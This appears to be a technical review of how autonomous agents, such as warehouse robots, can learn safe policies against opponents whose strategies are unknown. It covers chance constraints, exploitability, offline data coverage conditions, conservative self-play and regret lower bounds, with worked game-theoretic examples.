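# Learning safe policies without prior data on other agents in non-cooperative environments

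## Acting safely among agents whose strategies are unknown

Autonomous agents such as mobile robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs often act among other agents with their own goals. Designers can usually describe the physics of the environment and what their own agent should achieve, but they may know very little about how the other agents choose their actions, and they may have no recordings of those agents to learn from. Researchers in robotics, game theory and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) have studied how an agent can still learn to behave safely.

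A robot that carries pallets from a loading dock to a row of shelves may have to cross a lane that robots from two other firms also use. Its designer knows its destination, how hard it can brake, and how it moves. In each time step, its position changes by its current velocity times the length of the step, and its velocity changes by its current acceleration times the length of the step. Sensors measure the other robots' positions and speeds. The designer does not know where the other robots are heading, how much clearance their software keeps, or whether they brake, swerve or carry on when something cuts in front of them.

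The robot being designed is the ego agent. "Opponent" means any other agent, adversarial or friendly, as in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017). An opponent's type consists of its hidden goal, aggressiveness and safety distance.

In warehouses, industry standards reduce some of the uncertainty about other robots by having them share their plans. VDA 5050 is an open interface through which one control system can run a mixed fleet. The Robot Report (2026), in *VDMA*, describes how its version 3.0 lets robots plan their own routes between waypoints and share those paths with the central controller. MassRobotics, a non-profit innovation centre, has published a standard under which robots send a status message that includes their future destination. With this information, a system can largely predict where other robots are going, but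 not how they will react when something blocks their path. The approach also doesn't carry over to races, where rivals have no reason to share their plans.

### The stochastic game

Such a situation is usually formalized as a stochastic game. *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems* (Berducci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses one to model an ego robot that must reach its goal among robots whose parameters it does not know, a problem very like the warehouse crossing.

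At time t the environment is in a state sₜ, here the positions and velocities of all the robots. Each agent i picks an action according to its policy πᵢ, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, possibly at random. The actions of all the agents together form the joint action aₜ, and a transition function f gives the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A reward function scores the ego agent's progress up to a time horizon T, and a discount factor makes later rewards count less. The designer controls one policy, π₁. The other policies, π₂ to π_q, have parameters that the ego agent cannot observe. The starting positions and these hidden parameters come from a probability distribution ρ₀.

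Acting safely is difficult because the ego agent chooses only one component of the joint action aₜ. Suppose that the ego robot enters the lane as another robot approaches, and that they collide unless the other one brakes. If the other robot brakes 95% of the time, entering carries a 5% risk of collision. If it brakes 20% of the time, the risk is 80%. The physics, the visible state and the ego robot's action are the same in both cases. The ego agent's optimal policy is therefore a function of the other agents' policies, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues state formally. When those policies stay fixed, the ego agent in effect faces an ordinary environment, and single-agent learning methods suffice. When the other agents are learning too, the optimal policy can change as they learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on policies that take other policies as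 input, notes that the ego agent's expected return can then change even if its own policy and the physical environment do not.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of robot learning, lists agents with unknown plans among the sources of uncertainty, along with noisy sensors and imperfect models of the robot. This grouping is convenient but obscures that another agent's behavior, unlike the unknown mass of a payload, can depend on how the robot drives. Another robot may brake, for example, in response to the ego robot's driving.

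### What "non-cooperative" implies

In this setting, agents are "non-cooperative" if each has its own goal and no duty to disclose how it will pursue it. They need not want to do harm, and the other firms' robots have as much reason to avoid a crash as the ego robot. In *Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty* (2025), one controlled agent and one outside agent "compete" only in that each is building a path to its own destination while they are close to each other.

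An agent may know little about its partner even when both would gain from working together. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts the stag alone does worst. The learning agent sees only its partner's actions and has no access to the partner's policy parameters, rewards or learning rule.

Ganzfried (2022) observes in *Safe Equilibrium* that a maximin strategy, which prepares for opponents who try to minimise one's payoff even against their own interest, leads to very conservative play. Assuming that opponents are rational in the way the designer expects is also risky. An opponent may value the outcomes differently or may have computed a different solution of the same game, and either can look like irrationality to an outside observer.

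### The prior-data problem

An ego agent can learn other agents' habits before it is deployed if recordings of their behavior are available. Earlier methods for tuning a robot's safety controller mostly dealt with single agents or cooperative teams, and often relied on plenty of historical data. At the ICRA robotics conference in 2024, Berducci and colleagues argued that such data may not exist in non-cooperative settings, because other agents may be reluctant to reveal their strategies. Any data that do exist may then not cover a sufficient variety of strategies. Berducci and colleagues call this problem "prior-data scarcity".

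The argument contains two separate complaints, that records may not exist and that existing records may cover too little. A year of camera footage from the warehouse lane could document thousands of uneventful crossings, but if nothing ever cut in front of a rival's robot that year, the footage doesn't show how that robot would react.

Ganzfried reports the same difficulty in game theory. Programs that model an opponent typically need expert knowledge and databases of historical play, and often neither is available. Both papers treat the lack of records as evident and don't measure how common it is. That seems fair for a competitor's racing tactics, but more doubtful for routine traffic in a warehouse whose robots all report to one controller. To work without such records, Berducci and colleagues have the ego agent learn how cautious to be by interacting with the other agents.

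### Three meanings of "safe"

Control engineers usually call a system safe if its state never leaves a safe set. They define the set with a function h, so that a state s is safe when h(s) ≥ 0. For the pallet robot, h could be the distance to the nearest other robot minus half a metre. The set is "forward invariant" if every run that starts in it stays in it forever, and Berducci and colleagues use this as their definition of safety for the system as a whole. To guarantee that the pallet robot never comes within half a metre of another robot, the designer must be able to bound where the other robots will be a moment from now. Berducci and colleagues concede that limited information about the other agents rules out full guarantees of this kind.

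They therefore fall back on a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation at a chosen limit d:

P(minₜ h(sₜ) < 0) ≤ d

With d = 0.01, the pallet robot may breach its half-metre clearance on one crossing in a hundred. The formula above, from the 2024 version, covers a whole run. In the 2023 version, the constraint applies to the state at a time t, P(h(sₜ) < 0) ≤ d, which can be far more lenient. If each step had an independent 0.001 probability of violation, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred-step run would be about 9.5%. The probability in the constraint also depends on ρ₀, the assumed mix of starting positions and opponents, so it does not apply if the real opponents come from a different mix.

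Brunke and colleagues rank the strict requirement above the probabilistic one, and both above "soft" constraints. A soft constraint discourages violations by adding a penalty for them to the learner's objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will avoid them.

In game theory, safety means a limit on losses. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Ganzfried calls a strategy safe if its expected payoff is at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

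### Best response, value and exploitability

Let a win pay +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The ego player's payoffs are then:

| Ego plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. In rock, paper, scissors, the best response to an ego player who always picks rock is paper, and the ego player then loses one point every round. If the ego player instead picks each option with probability one third, its average payoff is zero whatever the opponent does. Zero is the equilibrium value of the game, the average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. *Semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors*, a paper on a variant of the game, notes that this uniform mixture is the only optimal strategy in the standard game.

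*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1. A player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of ¼, because the worst case is an opponent who always plays paper, against whom the player averages −½ + 0 + ¼ = −¼. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

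The uniform mixture suits an agent without data because it can be computed from the payoff table alone. But it also earns zero on average against an opponent who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win a point every round.

A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a player has one coin, bets it on a single round, and counts as safe as long as they still have money. The uniform mixture limits the average loss to zero, which is the best guarantee the game allows. But it loses the round, and so leaves the safe set, with probability 1/3, which violates any chance constraint with d below 1/3.

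A player who always picks rock might face a population in which 99 of every 100 opponents always pick scissors and the other always picks paper. This player goes broke with probability 0.01, so it satisfies a chance constraint with d = 0.01, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. If paper players become common, the player violates the chance constraint too.

A policy can also stay within the safe set and still incur large losses. A pallet robot parked in a corner may never come near another robot if the others steer around stationary objects, but it delivers nothing, and its losses grow throughout the shift. Berducci and colleagues saw a milder form of this in simulation, where some settings of the safety controller made the ego robot so cautious that it failed to reach its goal.

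Equilibrium play gives its guarantee only in two-player zero-sum games, and traffic is not one. Ganzfried uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0; if one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other +1; if neither does, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. Against a driver who always goes straight, that strategy averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, whereas always swerving guarantees at least −1. In the other two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If each driver plays the equilibrium in which the other swerves, both go straight and get −10.

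Ganzfried proposes assuming that the opponent acts to hurt the ego player with some probability ε and plays a best response otherwise. In Chicken, a fairly small ε is enough to change the recommended strategy, which switches from the 0.9 mixture to always swerving once ε passes 0.1.

### Learning before use and learning in use

Papers on this subject use "online" learning and "direct interaction" to refer to both training-time and deployment-time interaction, which carry very different risks. Training-time interaction happens before anyone relies on the policy, usually in a simulator. Deployment-time interaction happens with the real opponents while the policy is in use, when mistakes have real consequences.

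Berducci and colleagues write that they use direct interaction with the other agents to uncover their intentions. In their experiments, this interaction took place during training rather than deployment. In the robot task, the learner trained for a million steps in a simulator that ran 15-second episodes with 3 to 7 robots and drew the other robots' safety distances at random. A collision added 1 to a cost signal and damaged nothing. The trained policy takes in the last five states, so it can respond to what an opponent has just done without further learning.

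*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses the word "online" even more loosely, since its protocol lets agents sample from deliberately adverse versions of the environment. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a simulator, but nobody would deliberately create such conditions on a working warehouse floor.

When a policy learns by interacting with simulated opponents during training, the danger is that real opponents will behave differently. The researchers wrote the simulated robots, so success against them shows only that the policy can handle strategies the researchers already knew how to produce. Berducci and colleagues' method does not explicitly quantify its uncertainty about the other agents, and they acknowledge that it has limited ability to guarantee safety in all scenarios.

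Learning from interaction during deployment removes the mismatch, but mistakes then happen on real robots. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy because failures break expensive hardware. Data also come slowly. To be 95% confident that the pallet robot collides on fewer than one crossing in a hundred, its designer would need about 300 crossings in a row without a collision, assuming the other robots' reactions don't change over those crossings.

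## What records of other agents would have to contain

Recordings of other agents help the ego agent only if they show the right situations. In offline learning, the learner must work out a policy from a fixed log, without trying anything new. For an agent acting alone, the log only needs to cover the optimal policy, meaning that it contains every state and action this policy would produce. The learner can then apply pessimism, which means marking down each action according to how rarely it appears in the log. This barely marks down the optimal policy, because the log covers it well, so the learner finds a policy that is nearly as good.

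*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that this is not enough once there is an opponent. The learner starts without knowing the payoffs or how joint actions change the state. It must use only the log to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

### Three levels of coverage

Write μ for a strategy of the ego player, ν for one of the opponent, and (μ\*, ν\*) for the equilibrium pair. Cui and Du compare three assumptions about the log:

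- Single strategy concentration: the log covers the pair (μ\*, ν\*).
- Unilateral concentration: the log covers (μ\*, ν) for every ν, and (μ, ν\*) for every μ.
- Uniform concentration: the log covers every state and every joint action at every time step.

Consider a one-step, two-player game in which each player has ten actions and an equilibrium strategy that uses only one of them. Single strategy concentration requires records of one of the 100 joint actions, unilateral concentration requires 19, and uniform concentration requires all 100. In rock-paper-scissors, all three assumptions require all nine joint actions, because each player's equilibrium strategy mixes all three moves.

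Unilateral concentration is sufficient because the learner can verify an equilibrium without knowing what happens when both players deviate from it. To know that μ\* secures the equilibrium value, the learner must know what μ\* earns against every reply, which the pairs (μ\*, ν) show. To know that no other strategy secures more, it only needs to know that no μ earns more than that value against ν\*, which the pairs (μ, ν\*) show.

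### Two games with the same log

Cui and Du use two one-step games to show that less is not enough. The numbers are payoffs to the ego player, which the opponent tries to keep low.

| Ego plays | Game 1, against b₁ | Game 1, against b₂ | Game 2, against b₁ | Game 2, against b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 (unseen) | 0.75 | 1 (unseen) | 0.75 |

The log contains equal shares of (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂), and nothing on (a₂, b₁). In Game 1 the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), which gives the ego player 0.25. Switching to a₂ would cut that payoff to 0, and switching to b₂ would raise the opponent's loss to 0.5. In Game 2 the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), which gives the ego player 0.75. Switching to a₁ would cut that payoff to 0.5, and switching to b₁ would raise the opponent's loss to 1. The log covers the equilibrium pair in both games, so it satisfies single strategy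 concentration. It fails unilateral concentration only because it lacks (a₂, b₁).

Both games produce exactly the same log, so a learner must recommend the same strategies for both. Suppose it recommends an even mix to each player. In Game 1, the ego player then averages ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.125 against b₁, which is 0.125 below the equilibrium value. The opponent's even mix concedes 0.375 whichever action the ego player picks, which is 0.125 more than necessary. In Game 2, the ego player averages 0.625 against either reply, which is also 0.125 below the equilibrium value, and the opponent concedes ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875 to a₂, also 0.125 more than necessary. The total gap is 0.25 in each game, and no other recommendation gets it below 0.25 in both. More records of the same three cells would not help, because the payoffs have no noise and the learner already knows them.

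Which cells the log contains matters more than how many. If the log for Game 1 had included (a₂, b₁) and left out (a₂, b₂), three cells would have been enough. The ego player could see that a₁ guarantees it at least 0.25 and that b₁ holds its payoff to at most 0.25, whatever the value in the missing cell.

Cui and Du conclude that no assumption weaker than unilateral concentration allows a learner to find the equilibrium in every game. They add in a footnote that there could be other minimal conditions, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs. In a particular game, a designer may need less from the records if they can work out the missing payoff another way. The designer of the pallet robot can compute from the physics what happens if neither robot brakes, but the log would still be the only evidence of how often the other robot carries on.

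### How much data the guarantee takes

Given unilateral concentration, Cui and Du's algorithm works backwards from the last time step. At each state it solves a small payoff table twice, once with the estimates lowered where data are thin, to find a cautious strategy for the ego player, and once with them raised, to find one for the opponent. With high probability, the total gap of the resulting pair is at most about

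√(C\*SABH³/n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of recorded episodes, H the number of time steps in each, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions open to the ego player and the opponent. C\* measures how badly the log under-represents the plays that matter. For each state and joint action, take how often it comes up when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything at all, and divide by how often it comes up in the log. C\* is the largest such ratio, for whichever equilibrium makes it smallest.

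In the two-game example, C\* is infinite because the log never contains (a₂, b₁). If one record in 1,000 contained it, C\* would be 1,000. The guarantee would then hold, but it would require roughly 333 times as much data as it would if each relevant play made up a third of the records.

The bound applies only once n reaches C\*SABH⁴. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions per player, five time steps and C\* = 10, that is 250,000 episodes (again ignoring constants), and the gap could still be about 0.45 in a game whose total payoff ranges from 0 to 5. Halving that gap would take a million episodes. Real tasks may need far fewer episodes than this worst-case bound suggests, but it is unrealistic to expect to collect this many from a competitor.

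Cui and Du don't know whether the factor AB is avoidable when players move simultaneously. It disappears when they take turns, because each player then has a deterministic equilibrium strategy.

### Replies that opponents have reason to withhold

Cui and Du take the log as given. If the opponent can influence what goes into it, the gaps are unlikely to be random. Suppose the opponent in their example knows which game is being played. In Game 1, b₁ is its best reply to a₂ and lowers the ego player's payoff from the recorded 0.75 to 0, so showing b₁ in advance would warn the ego player against a₂. In Game 2, b₁ would be a blunder, but the opponent would also prefer to keep it out of the log, because an ego player who fears a payoff of 0 will choose a₁ and get 0.25 when it could have had 0.75.

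If the ego player hedges by playing the even mix, hiding the cell leaves the opponent 0.125 better off in either game. The ego player therefore cannot even tell which game it is in from the fact that the opponent hid the cell.

This makes the narrow records that Berducci and colleagues criticize a more serious problem than a shortage of footage. A racing team gains nothing by showing in practice sessions how it defends against a late overtaking move. In the warehouse lane, such joint actions are missing because they rarely happen. In both cases, the log has the least data on situations where a wrong guess has the worst consequences.

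### What newer results changed

Recent work has mostly kept unilateral coverage as the condition on the data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes uniform coverage as rarely possible in practice, and unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in both zero-sum and general-sum games. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the condition to games in which each player also has private information.

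The condition is circular because a designer must already know the equilibrium to check whether a log covers every deviation from it, but the designer needs the log to find the equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by measuring coverage around a known reference policy. The log must cover the cases where one player deviates in any way while the others follow that policy, and a designer can estimate from the data whether it does.

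Chen and Zhang also penalize each player for straying from its reference policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty the learner no longer needs pessimism, and its error bound for one-step games shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as in earlier bounds. With 100 times as much data, the bound therefore shrinks by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) had already reached the same rate for zero-sum games in *Beyond Pessimism*, still assuming unilateral coverage. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the analysis to games with many steps under the same assumption.

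The faster rate is for learning the equilibrium of the penalized game, in which the opponent also loses payoff for leaving its reference policy. A real opponent faces no such penalty. Weakening the penalty makes the game more realistic but increases a factor of exp(ηm) in the bound, where m is the number of players and η grows as the penalty weakens. For two players, this factor is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5. The designer also needs a plausible reference policy for the opponent and a log containing many departures from it, which are unavailable when the opponent is secretive.

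*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) notes that under unilateral coverage, the amount of data needed can grow with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions rather than their product. For ten robots with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million.

### Watching experts and populations

A log of excellent play can be a poor substitute for a broad one. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) examine a learner that doesn't know the payoffs and sees only recordings of two experts playing an equilibrium. They prove that for any method of learning from such recordings, there is a zero-sum game in which the strategies it produces stay far from equilibrium even with infinite data. The result covers behavior cloning, the simplest method, which copies how often the experts chose each action in each state.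 It holds even if the learner knows exactly how every joint action changes the state.

Two equilibrium players have no reason to leave their usual path of play, so a log of their games doesn't show how they would act in other states. An opponent can steer an agent that copies them into those states and exploit whatever it does there. An agent that imitates a lone expert doesn't have this problem, since nobody is trying to push it into states the expert never entered.

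Freihaut and colleagues propose letting the learner visit such states and ask the experts what they would do. The number of queries their two algorithms need to reach a gap of ε grows as 1/ε⁴ for one and 1/ε⁸ for the other, so halving the gap multiplies the queries by 16 or 256. The 1/ε⁴ algorithm requires a subroutine that computes best responses. An opponent who guards its strategy will not answer any queries.

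*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2025) studies a more cooperative setting. The ego agent watches members of a population play a repeated game with one another, and must then cooperate with a member itself. Each player has a private type that determines its payoffs, and the log contains both players' types and the full history of their moves.

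Members may rely on a handshake, in which a player's first k moves encode its type and a newcomer who gets them wrong is treated as an outsider. With N actions per player, there are N²ᵏ possible joint openings, or 59,049 for three actions and a five-move handshake. If all are equally likely, the ego agent must have seen about 56,000 of them to keep its chance of failing the handshake below 5%.

Copying the population's behavior for the whole game would require a log that grows exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues need far less data because their agent imitates members only during an opening phase, then commits to a strategy chosen so that a partner who responds sensibly ends up about as well off as before. With two actions per player and a five-round opening, the exponential factor in their bound is 4,096, compared with about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for copying a whole 100-round game.

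The saving assumes that members learn from experience and that any two of them reach an efficient outcome together. Without the second assumption, Loftin and colleagues show that even infinite data may not be enough, because the log may contain only poor outcomes and the members have no reason to signal their types. Rival firms' robots seem closer to this harder case, and a log of their behavior would not record their types.

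### Using a partial record cautiously

*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examines how to use an incomplete log without being misled by it. The learner has a simulator of the environment and a log of one opponent's behavior, but can't play that opponent before the real contest. The obvious approach, which the paper calls BC-First, clones the opponent from the log and trains a best response to the clone. However, the clone can be arbitrarily wrong in states missing from the log, and training leads the ego agent towards those states because the clone's errors look like weaknesses to exploit.

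Wu and colleagues propose a different objective:

max over π of min over μ ∈ C_D of J(π, μ)

Here π is the ego agent's policy, J its expected return, and C_D the set of all opponent policies μ that match the log D wherever D has data. The ego agent may exploit a habit recorded in D, but must assume that the opponent will act to minimize J wherever D has no data. Their algorithm, Constrained Self-Play (CSP), approximates this by training the ego agent and a model of the opponent together. The model is rewarded for the ego agent's losses and penalized for departing from the recorded actions.

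A small maze game shows the difference. Two players race for exits, and the first one out wins the value of their exit while the other loses the same amount. The ego agent can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256, with longer corridors to the more valuable ones. In the log, it always heads for 256, and the opponent always responds by running to an exit worth 64. BC-First assumes the opponent will do this whatever the ego agent does, so it heads for 16, which would win against that response. But the real opponent takes a quicker exit worth 4, so the ego agent loses 4. CSP accounts for that possibility and takes the safe exit worth 1.

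In a second version, the opponent always goes for 64, and the log includes cases where it does so even when the ego agent goes for 16. CSP, with unchanged settings, now takes the 16. Plain self-play, which trains against copies and does not use the log, still ends up with 1.

Wu and colleagues then tested the method on a chase between three predators and one prey. They used logs of 10 or 100 episodes in which the opponent played against either a random or a skilled player. Higher rewards are better, and the last row shows results for a policy trained directly against the real opponent.

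| Method | Prey, 10 random | Prey, 100 random | Prey, 100 skilled | Predators, 10 random | Predators, 100 random | Predators, 100 skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | −16.7 | −17.5 | −17.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| BC-First | −29.8 | −21.8 | −18.5 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Self-play (no log) | −17.6 | −17.6 | −17.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Real opponent | −16.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

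BC-First did worse in every column than ignoring the log. CSP came close to the policy trained on the real opponent, even with ten episodes. For the prey, though, CSP's lead over self-play is smaller than the reported spread of the self-play results, so the log added little there beyond what caution alone provides.

In a simulated contest where one humanoid robot tries to run past another, CSP won 65% to 88% of the time against four different blockers, compared with 46% to 72% for BC-First and 52% to 60% for self-play. In Google Football, a simulated soccer game, Wu and colleagues paired four scenarios with five opponents each. CSP had the highest win rate in 17 of the 20 pairings and tied for the highest in another. BC-First had a lower win rate than self-play in seven pairings.

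These experiments are better evidence for CSP than its theoretical guarantee is. Wu and colleagues bound the return lost to the approximation by R√(2δ)(1 + 2γδ/(1−γ)²), where R is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, and δ the largest KL divergence between the opponent model and the real opponent on recorded states. With γ = 0.99, the value they used in the chase, the bound is 93% of R even for a very good fit of δ = 0.001.

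Assuming the worst also suits some settings better than others. The pallet robot would count on another robot to brake only where the log shows it braking. Elsewhere, it would have to assume that the other robot might steer into a collision on purpose. Wu and colleagues concede that in cooperative tasks this assumption can make it nearly optimal never to leave the recorded situations, and agents in traffic share enough interests for the same problem to arise.

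The method also assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed. It does not protect against an opponent that behaved differently during logging, or one that changes its behavior in response to changes in the ego agent's.

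## What live interaction can reveal about a hidden strategy

Wu and colleagues' method needs a log of the opponent's behavior. Without one, an ego agent has to learn by interacting with the opponent. It sees the opponent's actions, but not the policy behind them or what the opponent would have done if the ego agent had acted differently. How much it can learn depends on the standard its designer sets and on how the opponent reacts to the agent.

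### Regret and the equilibrium value

Suppose the two agents meet for K episodes of H time steps each. In episode k the ego agent plays the policy μᵏ and the opponent plays νᵏ. Write V(μᵏ, νᵏ) for the ego agent's expected total reward in that episode. Its regret is

Regret(K) = max over μ of Σₖ [V(μ, νᵏ) − V(μᵏ, νᵏ)]

Regret is the gap between what the ego agent earned and what the best single policy in a baseline set μ would have earned against the policies the opponent actually played. The designer chooses μ. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average gap per episode shrinks to zero, which is the usual definition of successful learning.

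A less demanding goal is to earn the equilibrium value V\*. The shortfall is then Σₖ [V\* − V(μᵏ, νᵏ)].

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, illustrate the difference between shortfall and regret with an opponent who plays rock for the first half of K rounds and paper for the second half. The uniform mixture averages the equilibrium value of zero, so it has no shortfall. Always playing paper wins the first K/2 rounds and draws the rest, for a total of K/2. The uniform mixture therefore has a regret of K/2, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A player who noticed the switch and moved from paper to scissors could earn nearly K, so a player with zero regret could still earn only about half of what was available.

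In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can approach the equilibrium value against any opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed in 2002 that a learner can do this without knowing the game's dynamics in advance. Tian and colleagues (2021) showed that it can also do so without seeing the opponent's actions. According to Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, the total shortfall from the equilibrium value over K episodes grows only as √K for one of Tian and colleagues' algorithms, whatever the opponent does.

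Researchers still measure regret this way. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) defines it as the equilibrium value minus what the player earned, so each player's regret is the negative of the other's. A player who exploits a weak opponent therefore has negative regret, even if it could have won much more.

In a one-step game such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent can also meet the stricter standard. It keeps a weight for each action, increases the weights of actions that would have done well in past rounds, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. Its regret then grows no faster than a constant times √K. After 10,000 rounds, √K is 100, while always playing paper would have earned 5,000 against the opponent above.

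This works because once the ego player sees the opponent's move, it can tell how each of its own three moves would have done. But in a game with many steps, it sees only how the opponent acted in the situations that occurred during the episode. For example, if the pallet robot waits at the lane, it doesn't find out whether the other robot would have braked for it.

### An opponent that works like a combination lock

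Liu, Wang and Jin prove that low regret can be practically impossible for a learner that sees only the opponent's actions. In some games with only a few states and an opponent that never changes its policy, every such learner's regret over K episodes of H steps each is at least of order min{K, 2ᴴ}.

The proof uses an opponent that works like a combination lock, with a secret list of moves, one for each turn. The ego agent chooses among four moves each turn. The opponent remembers whether the ego agent has followed the list, but acts the same either way until the end, when it gives a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. A wrong first move looks the same as a right one, so the ego agent has to try complete lists one after another.

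Each turn takes two steps, one for the ego agent's move and one for the opponent's reply. An episode of H steps therefore has about H/2 turns and 4^(H/2) = 2ᴴ possible lists. With H = 20, that is 1,048,576 lists. Until the number of episodes, K, reaches that order, regret grows in proportion to K, so the learner makes no guaranteed progress. If each episode lasted 15 seconds, running a million of them nonstop would take about six months. With H = 40, running the required number would take about 520,000 years.

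The lock is an example of a hidden-state problem, in which an agent must act without seeing everything that determines what happens next. Liu, Wang and Jin show that an opponent can simulate any such problem. After each of the ego agent's moves, the opponent chooses the next state using the problem's transition probabilities. The opponent's action is the ego agent's next observation, so watching it provides no extra information. Researchers had already shown that some hidden-state problems take exponentially many episodes to learn, so some games against such an opponent do too.

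To act as a lock, the opponent must remember the ego agent's earlier moves. The problem remains even if the opponent is restricted to Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and time step. In a second construction, the opponent secretly draws one of H Markov policies at the start of each episode, and the lower bound becomes min{K, 2ᴴ}/H. With H = 20, this means an average loss of order 1/20 of a point per episode for about the first million episodes.

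Single-agent methods are enough against an opponent that follows one Markov policy. The problem becomes hard only when the opponent remembers earlier moves or switches between policies.

### What changes if the opponent reveals its policy

Liu, Wang and Jin next suppose that after every episode the opponent discloses the policy it has just played. For the lock, one disclosure would be enough, because the policy contains the secret list.

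Their algorithm extends the weighting method from single actions to whole policies. In each episode, it draws a baseline policy at random according to the weights and plays it. Once it sees the opponent's policy, it estimates the reward each baseline policy would have received against it and raises the weights of those that would have done well. The estimate includes a bonus that encourages exploration where the learner has little experience of how actions change the state.

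If the baselines are Markov policies, regret is at most of order √(H⁴S²AK), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the number of joint actions. This holds even if the opponent's policies depend on the whole history of the episode.

The ego agent can earn at most H points per episode, so the bound is informative only once it falls below HK. With ten states and two actions per player (A = 4), that takes 400H² episodes, ignoring constants. The table compares this with 2ᴴ, the number of episodes for which the lock can prevent progress.

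| Steps per episode (H) | Actions only: 2ᴴ | Policy revealed: 400H² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 40,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 160,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 640,000 |

The first column of results gives a lower bound for the hardest games, and the second gives an upper bound for all games. The ten-step row therefore does not mean that disclosure makes learning harder. The important comparison is how quickly the numbers grow with H.

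Disclosure also has limits when the baselines include policies that depend on the whole history and the opponent has exponentially many policies to choose from. Liu, Wang and Jin give an example with one state and two actions per player, where the ego agent scores a point only if it matches the opponent's last move. The opponent picks all its moves at random before each episode, so any learner gets the last move right half the time.

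In hindsight, however, some history-dependent policy would have done much better than the learner. With H = 20, the first 19 moves can form 524,288 different sequences, so over 100 episodes they are almost certainly all different. A policy that happened to pair each of those sequences with the right last move would have scored 100, while the learner averages 50. This gap reflects the benchmark more than the learner, because the opponent's earlier moves contain no information about its last one. Designers who want a useful measure of learning should therefore avoid too rich a set of baselines.

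Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm keeps a weight for every baseline policy, and with ten states, 20 steps and two actions there are 2²⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can achieve low regret in every such game in reasonable computing time. This applies even if the learner knows the game's dynamics and the opponent reveals its policy after choosing it from a small, known set.

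Competitors have little reason to make such disclosures.

### Opponents that react to the ego agent

Regret compares the ego agent with a policy it did not play, assuming that the opponent would have acted the same way. Suppose another robot waits at the lane whenever the pallet robot gave way to it last time, and the two take turns over 100 crossings. Ordinary regret treats the other robot's waits as fixed, so giving way looks like a mistake. But if the pallet robot never gave way, the other robot would soon stop waiting.

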